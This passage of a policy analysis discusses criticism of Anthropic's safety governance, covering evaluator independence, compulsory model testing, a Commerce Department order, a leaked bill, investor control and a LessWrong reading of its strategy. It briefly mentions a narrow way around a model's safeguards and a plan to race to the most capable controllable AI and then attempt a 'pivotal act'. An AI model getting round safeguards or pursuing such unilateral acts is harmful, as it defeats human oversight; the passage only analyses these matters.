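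Karpf's objection to outside evaluators is stronger because it does not depend on Amodei's motives. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because the government requires it. If AI companies pay evaluators as much as their own staff, the evaluators depend on the people they are checking. If they pay much less, the evaluators will probably eventually apply for jobs at those companies. Karpf compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to act as a check on the energy company Enron.

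In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions could react. He proposed compulsory testing of models above a certain amount of computing power, and wanted governments to be able to block dangerous ones. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had criticised an earlier essay. The university's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) argued that the proposal would turn Anthropic's reputation for safety into an asset that investors could price, and would burden smaller companies, universities and open-source developers that had not already paid for such tests.

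A fixed testing cost favours large companies. If testing costs $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while one with $50 million spends 20%. But the computing threshold would exempt developers of smaller models, which weakens the point about universities. Fudan's researchers may also have had a national interest in opposing the essay, because it called for tighter limits on China's access to chips.

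The Commerce Department's order came one day after the essay. Anthropic replied that the government's concern involved a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that the ability it exposed was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The company had just asked for governments to be able to block models, and now it was disputing a restriction on its own. Its objection looks self-serving, but it was also the right response if the risk was small.

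Anthropic later answered some of the criticism with actions, such as its 14-day wait and the delay to its next model. Amodei's November proposal for a law also partly addresses Karpf's complaint that the industry wanted to police itself, though the law's content matters. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credited the company with bold stands that required substantial sacrifice, but judged that a bill it had drafted, which leaked that autumn, was not clearly better than no bill because it would have overridden so much state law.

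Anthropic's plans for its shareholders are equally ambiguous. Olson (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way* that the company seemed to want Wall Street's money without giving investors much say. A company that expected to make unprofitable delays for safety would want that arrangement, but so would executives who just wanted to keep control.

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a LessWrong post (CA23, 2026), interprets Anthropic as both racing and sincere. The plan it describes, inferred from the company's behaviour, is to race to the most capable AI Anthropic thinks it can control, use its lead for alignment research, and then finish building superintelligence and gamble on a pivotal act. On this reading, Anthropic races because of its beliefs about risk. But according to the post, Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead left when the time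 comes to stop, which would allow very little safety work even if the company is completely sincere.
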